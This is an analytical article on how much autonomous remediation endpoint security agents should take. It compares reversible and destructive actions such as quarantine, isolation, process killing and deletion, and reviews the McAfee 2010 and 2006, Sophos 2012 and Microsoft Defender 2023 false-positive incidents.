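# Reversible and destructive actions by automated cyber-defense agents

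## What a security agent can do to a machine, and what can be undone

Endpoint security software runs on laptops, servers and other computers (endpoints), watches for signs of attack, and acts on what it finds. Antivirus programs have long done this to a limited extent by isolating suspect files. Current products also cut machines off the network, disable user accounts and stop running programs. A security agent is software that detects threats and acts against them without a person ordering each step, whether it follows fixed rules or runs on an AI model. Remediation is anything the agent does to stop a threat or repair its effects.

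People disagree about how much remediation an agent should carry out alone, because a wrong action harms the system it is meant to protect and a late one helps the attacker. *SecODD* (Kang, Yun and Choi, 2026) warns that mistaken high-impact responses can disrupt critical services and leave it unclear who is responsible for them. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), guidance from the US standards agency NIST, warns that an intruder may break into other systems while defenders hold off to watch. *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent* (Kott, 2023) considers a vehicle after malware has cut or faked its link to remote operators. If a criminal takes control of a fast-moving car, the defense has seconds or less to respond. Kott accepts that an agent may break the computer it defends, and weighs that risk against the losses if it does nothing.

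A popular approach is to let the agent take reversible actions on its own and require it to ask before taking any others. Whether this works depends on what counts as undoing an action, which is less obvious than the buttons in a security console make it seem.

### How the software decides

When a file arrives on a laptop, the security software computes its hash, a short code that changes when the file does, and looks for a match in its definition file, the regularly updated data it uses to identify malicious files. It also checks lists of known clean files. If it does not recognize the file, it queries the vendor's cloud service, and if the cloud has no record either, the product has to classify the file as good or bad, according to *Endurance Test* by AV-TEST, a laboratory that tests antivirus products. The software then looks for resemblances to known malware, such as similar code or a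 program that starts encrypting documents in bulk.

When a threat involves more than a single file, an alert can start an investigation. Microsoft's Defender for Endpoint, a security product for organizations, inspects files, processes (running programs), services and registry keys (stored Windows settings) for evidence connected with the alert. SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Enables Automatic Remediation in Defender for Endpoint* describes these steps and reports that Microsoft changed the default for customers who had opted into previews. Previously, a person had to approve any remediation; the new default was automatic action. Microsoft's *Automation levels in automated investigation and remediation capabilities* now recommends full automation, in which the software acts immediately on whatever it has classified as malicious. Customers who want an approval gate, which holds certain actions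 until a person agrees, can choose a lower setting.

### Why some verdicts are wrong

A false positive is a harmless file, process or user that the software flags as a threat. No design can eliminate all detection errors, as *Cure of Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1984) shows. Suppose a procedure D could always tell whether a program is a virus. Someone could then write a program P that runs D on itself and infects other programs only if D answers "not a virus". P does nothing if D answers "virus" and spreads if D answers "not a virus", so D is wrong either way and cannot exist. *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* (Evans, 2017) adds that detection methods can still work well in practice.

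Cohen's argument does not show which kind of error a detector must make. A program that never raises an alarm has no false positives, but it is useless. UT Austin's lecture *Intrusion Detection* points out that it is easy to catch every attack or to avoid every false alarm, but hard to do both.

The rarity of attacks makes it harder. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that the false alarm rate is what limits a detection system. Lecture slides from UBC (2012) that draw on Axelsson's work supply convenient numbers: a site logs 1,000,000 events a day and suffers one or two intrusions, each of which leaves ten records. With two intrusions, 20 records belong to attacks and 999,980 do not. If the detector catches all 20 and wrongly flags a fraction *f* of the rest, the share of alarms that are real is

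20 / (20 + 999,980 × *f*).

If the false-alarm rate *f* is one in a thousand, the detector handles 99.9 percent of harmless records correctly, but it still raises about 1,000 false alarms a day, and only about 2 percent of its alarms are real. For half of them to be real, *f* has to fall to about one in 50,000. Modern products combine many records before they act, so these exact figures may not apply to them, but the relation between *f* and the share of alarms that are real still holds. It matters to anyone who proposes to let an agent act whenever it is "99.9 percent accurate".

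Products differ a good deal in how many false alarms they raise. AV-Comparatives, another testing laboratory, ran consumer antivirus products over a collection of clean files in March 2026 (*Details of False Alarms*, 2026). Kaspersky raised 2 false alarms, Microsoft 3, McAfee 14 and Panda 54. Panda labelled nearly all of its false alarms just "Suspicious", without naming any known malware. The counts are useful for comparing products, but they are not true totals, because nobody has a complete collection of legitimate files. AV-Comparatives also notes that loose rules make a high detection score easy to get but produce more false positives, and that a rule which misfires on an obscure file can later misfire on an important one.

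### The actions and what a mistake costs

NIST sorts responses by stage. Containment stops a threat from spreading, for example by quarantine (moving a file to a locked store where it cannot run) or isolation (cutting a machine or account off the network while leaving its contents intact). Eradication removes the threat, for example by deleting malware or disabling accounts that an intruder has broken into. Recovery includes rebuilding machines and installing patches. NIST suggests that organizations consider automating some containment and some eradication, while still letting people choose these actions manually.

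These stages do not separate actions that can be undone from those that cannot. Disabling an account counts as eradication, but an administrator can quickly re-enable it. Halting an infected container (a packaged program running in its own compartment) counts as containment, but it can discard whatever the program held in memory. This section therefore considers each action separately.

| Action | What is lost if it was wrong | Who can reverse it | How long that takes |
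|---|---|---|---|
| Raise an alert | An analyst's time; after many false alerts, people's attention | Nobody needs to | None |
| Block a file | Use of the program wherever the block applies | An administrator, by removing the rule | Minutes |
| Quarantine a file | Use of the file and of any program that needs it | A user or administrator with the right access, often on each machine | Minutes per machine; much longer if the machine cannot start without the file |
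| Isolate a machine | Its network services and the work that depends on them | An administrator with the right role | Minutes if the machine still reaches the security service; otherwise someone must work on the machine |
| Disable an account | The person's access to mail, files and systems; automated jobs that use the account | An administrator of the accounts | Minutes |
| Kill a process | Unsaved work, open connections, evidence in memory | Anyone with access can restart the program; nobody can bring back uncaptured memory | Seconds or minutes for the program; never for the memory |
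| Delete a file | The file | Whoever holds a backup | Minutes to days; never without a copy |
| Rebuild a machine | Local data newer than the last backup, settings, evidence | IT staff, from backups | Hours to days |
| Install an update | Whatever the new version breaks; at worst, the machine will not start | IT staff or the vendor, if the old version still exists | Minutes by rollback (a return to the earlier version); days if staff must repair machines by hand |

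The times are order-of-magnitude estimates for a business network. They start when someone notices the mistake, and noticing can take longer than the repair.

Killing a process destroys whatever it held only in memory, including text typed since the last save and half-finished transfers. This is the entry most likely to mislead, because the program is still on the disk and restarts with a click. A well-built database recovers from its own log and loses only unfinished transactions, but a long calculation without checkpoints loses all its progress.

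Killing a malicious process can also destroy evidence, such as encryption keys or code that existed only in memory. An agent can copy the memory first, which preserves the evidence but usually doesn't let the program resume from where it stopped. Killing a process is routine in Microsoft's products. Microsoft's *Review remediation actions in the Action center* lists it among the actions that follow an automated investigation, along with quarantining a file and stopping a service. Judged by whether a saved state exists, a kill is reversible for the service but destructive for whatever was in memory.

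### What a true undo requires

An undo deserves the name when it meets three conditions, which come from Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, a study of AI agents' actions:

1. Someone or something saved the earlier state in full.
2. Whoever has to restore it has the access and the authority to do so.
3. Nobody outside has meanwhile seen the change or acted on it.

Deleting a file without a backup or killing a process leaves no saved state to restore. Quarantine normally keeps the file so that it can be restored. On a single Windows computer, Microsoft explains, the user opens the protection history and chooses "Restore". For organizations, Microsoft's *Take response actions on a file* describes a "stop and quarantine" command that also stops running processes and deletes associated registry keys. To recover the file, someone with administrator rights must run a command on each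 affected machine, which restores every custom-blocked file quarantined there in the last 30 days. Some files quarantined from network locations may be unrecoverable because the credentials that gave access to them have expired.

Isolating a machine deletes none of its data, but undoing the isolation can also fail without a working connection to the machine. Microsoft's *Take response actions on a device* says administrators can reconnect an isolated machine at any time because it stays connected to the security service, but it lists exceptions. Machines that reach the internet through a web proxy might not recover from isolation, and machines behind a full VPN tunnel (an encrypted link that carries all their traffic) lose contact with the service that would release them. For unresponsive Windows machines, administrators can force the release with a script that works on one named device and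 expires after three days.

It is easy to forget that undoing an action on a machine may not undo its effects on outsiders. Releasing an online shop's server from isolation restores its connection, but it doesn't bring back customers who saw an error page and bought elsewhere. An isolation that lasts two minutes overnight may affect nobody, while one left in place until Monday may cost a great deal. The effects therefore become harder to undo the longer the isolation lasts, at a rate that depends on what the machine does. A rollback can also erase work done since the agent's mistake, such as a day's orders entered by staff.

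When a defender cannot restore a machine's earlier state, it may still be able to compensate by supplying a substitute that the people affected will accept, such as a fresh copy of a deleted program, a new password for a destroyed one, or a rebuilt server loaded with last night's backup. Much of what IT departments call recovery is compensation, and it is often good enough. However, it has drawbacks and works only if the backups do, which is why NIST wants organizations to test backups and check them for tampering before use.

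### Severity and blast radius

Whether an action can be undone is separate from how much harm it does in the meantime. Severity is how bad the harm is for those affected. Blast radius is the number and importance of the systems that a wrong action would harm. An agent that permanently deletes one advertising email does little harm, even though the deletion can't be undone. Microsoft warns that isolating a server running Hyper-V, its software for hosting many virtual computers on one physical machine, also cuts off all of those virtual computers. An administrator can reverse the isolation with a click, but it may already have stopped a company's work.

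Some product limits affect how widely an action reaches, whether or not it is reversible. The stop-and-quarantine command covers at most 1,000 devices, does not apply to Microsoft-signed files, and shows a warning first when a file is widely used in the organization. An administrator can reach more machines by adding a blocking rule, so the device cap slows a mistake more than it prevents one.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a proposed framework for AI in software security, bases an agent's autonomy on five separate factors: how severe a mistake would be, how quickly it could be undone, whether a person has time to review the action, whether an independent check exists, and whether an attacker could influence the agent's inputs. The framework gives reversibility the most weight, on the ground that a mistake that can be undone does limited damage. For example, an agent may isolate a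 production machine without approval only if automatic restoration exists and has been tested. Otherwise, a person must approve the action.

### Where the positions divide

The most cautious position allows an agent acting alone to take only reversible actions. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026), a design for an AI-driven security operations center, follows this rule and requires a reversal script for every action. However, it counts cutting off a live session as reversible, even though this can lose unsaved work, as killing a process can.

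A second position also lets the agent take destructive actions, but only after a person approves them. Lenny Zeltser, writing for SANS, a security training organization, would require human approval for any action that people can't undo before the damage spreads. He would also redesign agents so that fewer actions need approval. For example, an agent that removes phishing emails would quarantine them instead of deleting them.

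The most permissive position is to give the agent full autonomy when confidence is high, even for destructive actions. Microsoft's recommended setting applies a version of this to items judged malicious. Kott goes further, arguing that the agent should act under rules of engagement that people set beforehand, because a person who steps in during an attack is too slow and too poorly informed to improve on the agent's decision.

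## McAfee, 2010: a quarantined system file that machines could not restore by themselves

Even the most cautious of these positions lets an agent quarantine a file without asking, because a quarantined file can normally be restored. On 21 April 2010, McAfee's antivirus software quarantined an essential Windows file on thousands of business computers. Copies of the file were easy to find, often on the same disk, but in most cases someone had to go to each computer to restore it.

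### The rule and the file it matched

At 6 a.m. Pacific time that day, McAfee released definition file (DAT) 5958, which added a rule for the malware W32/Wecorl.a. A McAfee spokesman quoted in Prince's *Buggy McAfee Security Update Takes Down Windows XP Machines* (2010) described the malware as a threat that attacks critical Windows programs and buries itself in memory. IT World Canada's *The McAfee update mess explained* rates the malware as relatively minor.

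The rule also matched svchost.exe, a legitimate Windows program that loads and runs many services, including networking and printing. Malware often injects itself into svchost.exe, a SANS incident handler told Krebs on Security (2010), so an antivirus rule has good reason to check it. BetaNews' *One very false positive* speculated that a single wrong character had made a rule about a malicious service apply to the program that runs it. A McAfee engineer later told customers, less specifically, that the definition was too loose to separate the malware from svchost.exe, according to an administrator's post on the blog 404 Tech Support (Jason, 2010, in *Follow-up*).

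According to McAfee, the error affected only Windows XP with Service Pack 3, the newest version of XP, although a few users reported trouble on Windows Vista. Service packs replace system files, so the rule probably matched only the build of svchost.exe that came with Service Pack 3. John Pescatore, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, estimated that XP with Service Pack 3 had half of the enterprise market, ITBusiness.ca reported.

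Many Service Pack 3 machines kept working, and McAfee attributed this to a setting called "Scan Processes on Enable" in VirusScan Enterprise, its business product. As the name suggests, the setting makes the scanner check programs already running when it starts. Svchost.exe is always running, so a machine with the setting on would apply the bad rule to it almost at once. McAfee's spokesman said the setting was off by default and companies that left it off were unaffected.

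Customers disputed that the setting was off by default. Mike Davis of Centrality, a British network support firm, told IT World Canada that fresh installations of McAfee's management software left it off but most upgrades turned it on. In its notes for one VirusScan patch, McAfee urged customers to switch the setting off after installing, which suggests the company knew it could be on. Leaving it off may not have fully protected machines either. US-CERT's *McAfee DAT 5958 Issues* (2010), a notice from the US government's computer emergency team, advised users to install the corrected definitions before running any scan by hand.

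### Quarantined, deleted or blocked

Accounts from the time disagree about what the software did to svchost.exe. Microsoft's alert, reproduced in Newton (2010), *McAfee false positive detection of w32/wecorl.a when using 5958 DAT file*, mentions only quarantine. IT World Canada reported that the software usually quarantined the file and occasionally deleted it. Readers who wrote to the SANS Internet Storm Center, which collects reports of network trouble, described both.

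Bruneau's *McAfee DAT 5958 Update Issues* (2010), the center's diary for that day, also records an error message showing that the scanner had failed to clean the file, denied access to it and carried on. This would leave svchost.exe in its folder but unusable. McAfee's repair instructions, reprinted in ABC13's *McAfee issues manual fix* (2010), also allow for the possibility that svchost.exe was present but empty.

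These accounts are compatible if some machines still had the file in quarantine and others had lost it entirely. IEEE Spectrum's *McAfee To Pay Reasonable Expenses For Fixing Last Week's False Positive Gaffe* quotes a statement in which McAfee acknowledged the same symptoms in both groups. It is unclear how many machines were in each. According to Microsoft's alert, an affected computer could shut down after an internal error, keep running without a network connection, or crash to a blue screen. Many machines restarted repeatedly.

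Quarantining svchost.exe rather than deleting it had limited benefit for the repair. Windows XP kept spare copies of the file in two of its own folders. The repair tool that McAfee released later searched those folders first and the quarantine store last, so it could often restore the file on machines that had deleted it. Machines with an intact copy in quarantine still needed a person to start the recovery.

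### Repair by hand

Large organizations managed VirusScan from a central server running McAfee's ePolicy Orchestrator. The server had helped spread the bad definitions quickly, and normally it could have sent out good ones just as quickly. But a machine without svchost.exe had no network connection, so the server could not reach it. Even with a connection, VirusScan Enterprise may not have been able to restore files remotely. After a false alarm in 2006, a McAfee spokesperson confirmed that it lacked this function, according to eWeek's *McAfee Scrambles to Contain Virus Definition Gaffe*.

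The obvious alternative was to carry the fix over on a USB stick. Unfortunately, as BetaNews pointed out, svchost.exe also hosts the service that handles USB drives, and some of the broken machines could not see them. McAfee's manual repair went as follows:

1. On a working computer, download the corrected definition file, number 5959, and copy it to a CD or USB stick.
2. Start the broken computer in safe mode, which loads only a minimal version of Windows, and install the new definitions.
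3. Look for svchost.exe in the Windows system folder. If it is missing or empty, open VirusScan's quarantine manager and choose "Restore".
4. If that fails, copy the file from one of the Windows backup folders, or from another computer with the same version of Windows.
5. Restart the computer normally.

Anyone repairing a machine had to install the new definitions before restoring svchost.exe, because the old rule would otherwise quarantine the file again. McAfee also supplied a small patch, EXTRA.DAT, that suppressed the faulty rule but did not restore the missing file.

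On Thursday, the day after the bad update, McAfee released its SuperDAT Remediation Tool, which suppressed the rule and restored the file in one run. Someone still had to carry it to each computer and often had to start safe mode first. Jason (2010), in *McAfee Nukes Windows XP Computers World-Wide*, found that the tool took two to three minutes per machine. He repaired dozens of machines and had to copy over a missing McAfee file on a few of them. Steve Shillingford, head of the forensics firm Solera Networks, put the average at 30 minutes of labor per computer. At that rate, a company with 1,000 broken machines would need 500 hours of labor, or more than twelve people working for a full week.

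Some administrators did repair machines remotely. One of Bruneau's readers set up a startup script that copied the patch from a server to each computer as it rebooted. It worked only on machines where svchost.exe was still in its folder, because those could still reach the network. Bruneau also suggested that Intel's vPro might allow remote repair. This hardware lets an administrator control a computer even when its operating system is not working, so it would not have needed the missing file.

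Getting instructions was hard too. McAfee warned customers not to restart a machine that had raised the alarm, but many could not open the warning page on the affected machine. Heavy traffic took down the company's support forum that afternoon. Criminals exploited the confusion by getting malicious pages into search results, and the security company ESET found three among the top ten results of one Google search (Prince, 2010, *McAfee AV Update Issue Should Make Businesses Consider Controlled Approach*). McAfee eventually offered to send customers the fix on a CD by express delivery (Prince, 2010, *McAfee Offers to Reimburse Users Affected by Buggy Security Update*).

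### How far the damage spread

McAfee released the update at 9 a.m. Eastern time and withdrew it within five hours. By 1:56 p.m., Krebs on Security had posted a statement from the company that it had removed the update from its download servers for businesses. This was too late for many customers. In northwest Iowa, computers at an emergency call center began to fail about an hour after the release, during a disaster exercise. Hale (2010), in *How McAfee turned a Disaster Exercise Into a REAL Learning Experience*, recounts that IT staff mistakenly suspected a worm and shut down all the equipment on the shared city and county network to stop it from spreading, a much larger containment than the software's own. They needed about an hour to find the real cause.

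McAfee put the damage at less than half of one percent of its business customers and a smaller share of its consumers, but refused to say how many computers that meant. IEEE Spectrum mentions guesses as high as 300,000, which is half a percent of McAfee's 60 million business users. However, a percentage of customers is a poor guide to the number of machines if one customer can be a large company. Infosecurity Magazine's *McAfee blames QA process change for faulty update* cites US reports of 50,000 computers stuck rebooting at a single multinational. The Associated Press, in a story the Deccan Herald ran as *McAfee antivirus program goes berserk*, estimated from online postings that at least thousands of computers were affected, and possibly hundreds of thousands.

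Some of the organizations provided essential services. About a third of Rhode Island's hospitals postponed elective surgery and stopped treating non-trauma patients in their emergency rooms, a hospital spokeswoman told the Associated Press. Kentucky's state police had to shut down the computers in their patrol cars. At the University of Kentucky's hospital, the update hit about 40 percent of computers and staff switched to paper, according to Kentucky Kernel's *McAfee update infects hospital computers* (2010). In Australia, the supermarket chain Coles lost about 1,100 checkout registers and closed some stores because too few still worked, the technology site Delimiter reported. The update also hit the chipmaker Intel. An analyst visiting its headquarters told AFP that laptops began crashing around him (AFP's *McAfee: rogue anti-virus slipped quality controls* (2010)).

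Recovery took from hours to days. The Kentucky hospital expected to finish on Thursday, and the Iowa staff hoped to have 99 percent of their machines running by Thursday lunchtime. Late that day, McAfee estimated that most affected systems worldwide were working again.

### Why testing missed it, and what McAfee promised

McAfee's spokesman said that day that the update had passed quality testing. The next day Barry McPherson, the executive in charge of support, explained that a recent change to the test environment had let the faulty file through. The engineer who met Jason's group in May said that a colleague with about 15 years at McAfee had altered the environment to match the systems of a government defense customer, and that nobody had changed it back. In that configuration, the tests did not reveal the problem on Service Pack 3.

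Besides the testing, Pescatore criticized the software for not displaying a warning before it quarantined or deleted svchost.exe. Such a warning would have been a simple approval gate, but I doubt it would have helped much on an ordinary office computer, where a user told that a file contains a virus will probably agree to remove it. A warning to an administrator would have been more likely to help, provided the software waited for the answer.

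To better protect system files, McAfee promised to add a whitelist of critical ones to Artemis, its cloud service for looking up file hashes. Such a whitelist need not exempt a system file that malware has altered, because the altered file has a different hash. iTnews' *McAfee apologises for security update blunder* also reports that McAfee promised extra testing for any release that affects critical system files. According to Jason's notes, McAfee would now put every definition file through three rounds of testing and use automatic controls to prevent a change to the test environment from being left in place again.

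The whitelist made the protection depend on Artemis working properly. Ullrich (2013), in *McAfee Artemis/GTI File Reputation False Positive*, documents a server fault in July 2013 that caused Artemis to flag harmless files. One commenter had four affected computers that still started, but neither of McAfee's recovery tools could restore the files lost from the Windows system folder.

Customers could also protect themselves by letting others install each update first. Rothman (2010), in *Who DAT McAfee Fail?*, recommends that most companies wait a day or two, except when a threat is urgent, while Pescatore thought a few hours would be enough. Both accept that waiting leaves machines exposed to new malware for longer. Jason adds that a faulty update would go unnoticed if every customer waited.

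McAfee offered to reimburse "reasonable expenses" for repairs, an offer that Virus Bulletin's *McAfee offers payments to cover FP cleanup costs* (2010) considered unusual for a false positive. According to Jason's notes, the reimbursement was offered to home users and home offices, while businesses got a free subscription to a service that checks their security setup. McAfee's chief executive expected the incident to cost the company at least one to two cents per share, according to CRN's *McAfee Q1 Profits Decrease On Delayed Deals, Botched Antivirus Update*.

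### Whether the quarantine was reversible

Waghmare and Sufi's first condition for a true undo is a saved copy of the earlier state. In this case there were usually several copies of the system file, in quarantine, in the Windows backup folders and on the installation disc. BetaNews expected users to lose a few days of working time but probably none of their work.

The second condition calls for both access and authority. The administrators had the authority but lost access because their connection to the machine depended on the file that the software had removed. An undo must not depend on the component that the action removes. Administrators can detect such a dependency by removing the component from a spare machine and trying to restore it from their usual desk. Checking permissions and backups does not reveal it. The same problem can arise without a quarantine, as in the CrowdStrike outage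 of 2024, when staff had to repair machines by hand.

The third condition concerns effects on outsiders. Hospitals turned patients away and Coles closed stores before anyone could repair the computers. Restoring svchost.exe did not undo those effects, and McAfee's offer apparently did not cover the resulting losses.

One remedy would have been for the antivirus software to detect that Windows kept failing after a quarantine and restore the file locally, without waiting for a command. Malware could then escape quarantine by crashing the computer, but restoring only files that match a locally stored list of genuine Windows files would largely prevent this. McAfee's announced plans were mostly about preventing the next false alarm. The engineer did promise Jason's group that rolling back a bad definition file would become easier and would work in worse conditions, but such a rollback withdraws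 the faulty rule without restoring the quarantined file.

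## Quarantine or delete: three false alarms with different settings

The McAfee incident of 2010 is a poor test of whether quarantine is safer than deletion, because losing svchost.exe crippled a Windows XP machine either way. False alarms about nonessential programs are more informative, especially when customers of the same product had chosen different responses. McAfee had such an incident in 2006, and Sophos, a British security company, had one in 2012. In 2023, Microsoft Defender deleted program shortcuts outright, and recovery depended on what other parts of Windows had saved.

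### McAfee's definition file 4715

At 10:35 a.m. Pacific time on Friday 10 March 2006, McAfee released definition file 4715, which flagged hundreds of harmless programs as W95/CTX, a low-risk Windows virus. InformationWeek's *McAfee's antivirus running strange* (2006) lists Excel, Adobe's Flash, the Google Toolbar installer, several hardware drivers and parts of Java among the flagged programs. McAfee's list had more than 330 files but left out Oracle programs that users had reported. The false alarms lasted more than five hours.

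eWeek reported that only on-demand scans, which check a disk on a schedule or on command, produced the error. So a computer that ran no such scan with the bad file lost nothing. Some administrators made things worse by responding as they would to a real outbreak. SANS Internet Storm Center's *McAfee 4715 DAT False Positive Deletion Reports Follow-up* (2006) quotes one who forced scans on every machine in the network and ended up with hundreds of quarantined files on each. Another administrator suspected a false alarm after the scanner flagged files on an original Microsoft Office CD.

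The software quarantined files by default, according to The Register (2006), but customers could choose deletion as a secondary action. McAfee told customers to put quarantined files back in their original locations, which was a lot of work without a tool. One site reported 3,700 quarantined files on just over 100 PCs, and a count of similar size, perhaps from the same site, covered 297 different file names. McAfee wrote a program to restore the files and made it generally available on 14 March, four days after the error. Administrators could send the program to their machines through McAfee's management server because these computers, unlike those affected in 2010, still had a network connection. The first version did not support Chinese, Japanese or Korean systems.

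McAfee advised restoring deleted files from a backup or with System Restore, the Windows feature that returns a computer to an earlier configuration. On 13 March the company was still looking into whether it could make an "Undelete" tool. One system administrator told The Register that staff were reinstalling Excel, Java and Adobe software by hand, and that the scanner had also deleted many small network management programs.

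Reinstalling requires an intact installer, which the scanner could also damage. A Storm Center reader warned that the scanner followed mapped drives, which are server folders that appear as local disks. If permissions allowed, it could remove programs from the shared folder that staff would normally install from.

At Auburn University, security staff could not tell from the definition file alone which machines had lost programs. Wilson (2006) explained in *McAfee DAT 4715 problem* that a computer with the corrected file might already have run a scan with the bad one, so users and administrators had to check the scan logs. A quarantine folder makes this check easier because it contains the missing files.

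### Sophos and its own updater

On 19 September 2012, Sophos released a detection rule that flagged programs with an update function as malware called Shh/Updater-B. These included Sophos's own updater and the updaters for Flash, Java and Dell computers. Sophos issued a correction that evening, but many machines could not download it because the Sophos software had blocked or removed its own updater.

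Sophos's product normally tried to clean an infected file first. It had no cleaning routine for Shh/Updater-B, so it went straight to the secondary action that each customer had set. *Sophos False Positive Warning* (2012), a blog post that reproduces the company's instructions, gives a different recovery for each setting:

| Secondary action | Where the file ended up | What administrators had to do |
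|---|---|---|
| Deny access (the default) | In its original folder, blocked | Exclude Sophos's folders from scanning or briefly switch scanning off, update, then acknowledge the alerts |
| Deny access and move | In a folder named INFECTED | Follow the same steps, then copy the files back by hand |
| Delete | Nowhere | Reinstall Sophos from the central console or with another deployment tool |

The "move" setting is quarantine in the usual sense, although Sophos also used the word for files that it had only blocked. Sophos advised customers to choose "deny access" over the other two settings, and AusCERT's *An issue has been identified in Sophos Anti-Virus* (2012) passed that advice on to Australian organizations. Blocking was the easiest to undo because the file stayed in its folder and administrators could release it by changing the policy.

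An administrator named Christian described such a recovery years later in *Is anyone actually enabling Automatic Cleanup in their policies?*, a thread on Sophos's forum. Christian arrived at work to find alerts from hundreds of machines, and within ten minutes had found the instructions and set the exclusions. The machines then began to recover, but a fair number did not. Despite the safest setting, local administrators had assumed an attack and deleted every reported file by hand, including files on three or four servers.

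Other accounts describe more difficulty recovering blocked or quarantined files. The central console could not release items from quarantine, so a reader of The Register's *Sophos antivirus classifies its own update kit as malware* (2012) expected to have to visit every affected machine. Customers with other management software could avoid these visits. In *Anybody been bitten by the Sophos Shh/Updater-B false positive?*, delichty91 reports using one such product to repair a large number of systems remotely, after spending most of a day and a half getting the repair to work.

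Deletion did the most damage to other companies' software. In a comment on *Sophos detecting itself as SHH/Updater-B* (Liston, 2012), an IT worker at a medical facility wrote that Sophos had deleted updaters from hundreds of PCs. It had also deleted a file that the electronic health records program needed, so the program crashed each time staff opened it. The commenter considered this a threat to patient safety. Reinstalling Sophos would not have restored the file.

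Sophos later supplied a repair script. According to its notes (Sophos' *FixUpdate v6.1*), the script could restore files that the scanner had moved, but it could only report most deleted ones. The exceptions were Sophos's own components, which it could replace with fresh copies from an installation folder. Customers who had chosen "move" or "delete" also had to check all their other applications, according to a Sophos alert copied into the forum thread *Sophos False Positives 9/19/2012* (2012). Some programs might appear to work but never update again. A missing Flash or Java updater leaves a computer open to attacks that a later patch would have stopped, and it may be months before anyone notices.

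After the incident, Sophos said it would replace the "Delete" function with a "robust recoverable quarantine functionality", according to Softpedia's *Sophos Blames Update Incident on Error Made by Analyst, Other Factors*. By 2023, Sophos products kept a copy of each cleaned-up file in a store called SafeStore, according to a reply to LHerzog on the company's forum.

### The Defender rule that deleted shortcuts

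Microsoft Defender has optional rules that block behavior common in attacks. One stops macros, small programs inside Office documents, from calling Windows system functions. On 13 January 2023, a faulty update made this rule match ordinary shortcuts, the files behind the program icons on the desktop, taskbar and Start menu. Defender deleted the shortcuts. The programs themselves mostly remained, but users could no longer open them in the usual way.

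*Recovering from Attack Surface Reduction rule shortcut deletions* (Woodgate, 2023), Microsoft's account of the incident, lists four faulty versions of the detection data: 1.381.2134.0, 1.381.2140.0, 1.381.2152.0 and 1.381.2163.0. The corrected version was 1.381.2164.0. According to Microsoft's incident notices, reposted by AppRiver (2023), the incident began at 08:51 UTC and Microsoft released the correction at 18:03 UTC. Customers who had the rule switched off, or in an audit mode that only records matches, lost nothing.

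The corrected version stopped further deletions but restored no shortcuts. Microsoft at first said that customers would have to recreate them, according to TechSpot's *Microsoft Defender update kills Start Menu shortcuts and program files on Windows*. Microsoft then published a script that rebuilt shortcuts for 33 popular programs. The script first checked that each program was installed, according to gHacks' *Microsoft Script to restore (some) deleted Windows shortcuts after Defender ASR incident*. The script's third version, reprinted in Steijvers' *Verdwenen programma iconen Windows 11*, covered 46 programs, including Word, Chrome, Zoom and AutoCAD.

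This method replaces a lost file with a similar one. It works well for a plain shortcut to Excel. It cannot recreate a shortcut to an in-house program unless an administrator has added that program to the list. It also has no record of special options a user had put in the old shortcut, such as the name of a database to open.

The script looked for the original files in shadow copies, the disk snapshots that Windows keeps for restore points and backup programs. It searched Defender's log for the time the faulty version arrived and selected the latest snapshot from before then. It then went through the users' folders in the snapshot and copied back any shortcut that was missing from the current disk. Later versions did this by default and also recovered saved web links from the desktop and favorites folders. A separate program repaired the taskbar.

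A computer without a restore point or a suitable backup program might have no snapshot to recover from, and a snapshot could not contain shortcuts created after it was taken. Microsoft promised recovery only for "a significant sub-set of the affected applications". ITPro's *Windows Defender update deletes Start Menu, Taskbar, Desktop shortcuts* reported that some users found their shortcuts in the recycle bin of OneDrive, Microsoft's online storage service.

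Shadow copies served as Defender's substitute for a quarantine folder, but they were less reliable because they were made at times unrelated to the deletion. Shortcuts take up a few kilobytes each, so saving them before removal would have used almost no disk space and made the list of 46 programs unnecessary.

### How much the comparison can prove

In the McAfee and Sophos incidents, recovery from the same wrong verdict depended on whether files had been quarantined or deleted. Quarantined files could be restored with the right tool, while deleted files had to be restored from another copy, if one existed. Wesemann (2006), in *McAfee/NAI rolls bad pattern*, judged that quarantine made restoring files "considerably faster" but that it could still get messy. Nobody seems to have timed both kinds of recovery in the same organization, so the size of the difference is unknown.

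Customers chose their own settings, and their reasons may have affected the damage. The administrator who wrote to The Register in 2006 had selected deletion because of a suspected worm. Administrators who suspect a worm may scan more often, and with McAfee's error more scanning meant more lost files. Sophos customers who had changed the default may have had more unusual software, or may just have followed old advice that turned out badly. This bias could make deletion look worse than it is by increasing the number of files lost, but it cannot explain why Sophos's script restored moved files and only listed most deleted ones, which depended on whether a copy existed.

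The counts are weaker still. Quarantine leaves a count of the affected files, so administrators in 2006 could report 3,700, whereas accounts of deletion mostly name a few programs. In 2012 Sophos said that the "vast majority" of customers had default settings or Live Protection, a cloud lookup that limited the error, according to iTnews' *Sophos pins anti-virus bug on human error*. Sophos gave no figure for customers who had chosen deletion. In *Sophos false positive causes chaos* (Tullett, 2012), its South African partner estimated that the error had affected 35 percent of users there, but did not separate them by setting. In 2023, customers with Microsoft's cheaper licenses could not run the central searches for deleted shortcuts and had to check individual machines with a script.

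### The case for deletion

One argument for deletion is that blocked malware can still spread. Dell's *PowerScale*, a support article about network storage, notes that a Sophos product blocks an infected file without moving it, so a snapshot or a bulk copy can carry the file elsewhere. This is a good reason to move a file rather than block it in place, and it complicates Sophos's 2012 advice. It is a much weaker argument against quarantine, although someone can still restore real malware by mistake. Limiting restoration to administrators reduces that risk but slows recovery from false alarms.

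Vendors limit how long files stay in quarantine, which reduces the storage problem. WatchGuard's *Manage Quarantined Files* lists a limit of seven days for malicious files that the product cannot disinfect and 30 days for suspicious ones. WithSecure keeps files for 365 days by default and lets administrators change the period.

Legal duties can be harder to satisfy when an infected document contains personal data that a company has to erase, or material that it may not lawfully possess. For personal data, a short retention period and tight access rules will often be enough. Quarantine does not comply where the law requires immediate destruction, but a malware detector does not assess whether a file's contents trigger that duty, so a person should decide whether to delete the file.

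For ordinary malware, deleting a file immediately adds little protection over quarantining it. Microsoft's *System Center 2012 Endpoint Protection and False Positives* recommends quarantine as the default because administrators can restore a file without reinstalling the program. WatchGuard's software automatically restores files that turn out to be harmless, but Symantec's leaves them in quarantine even after corrected definitions arrive, according to a Broadcom support article.

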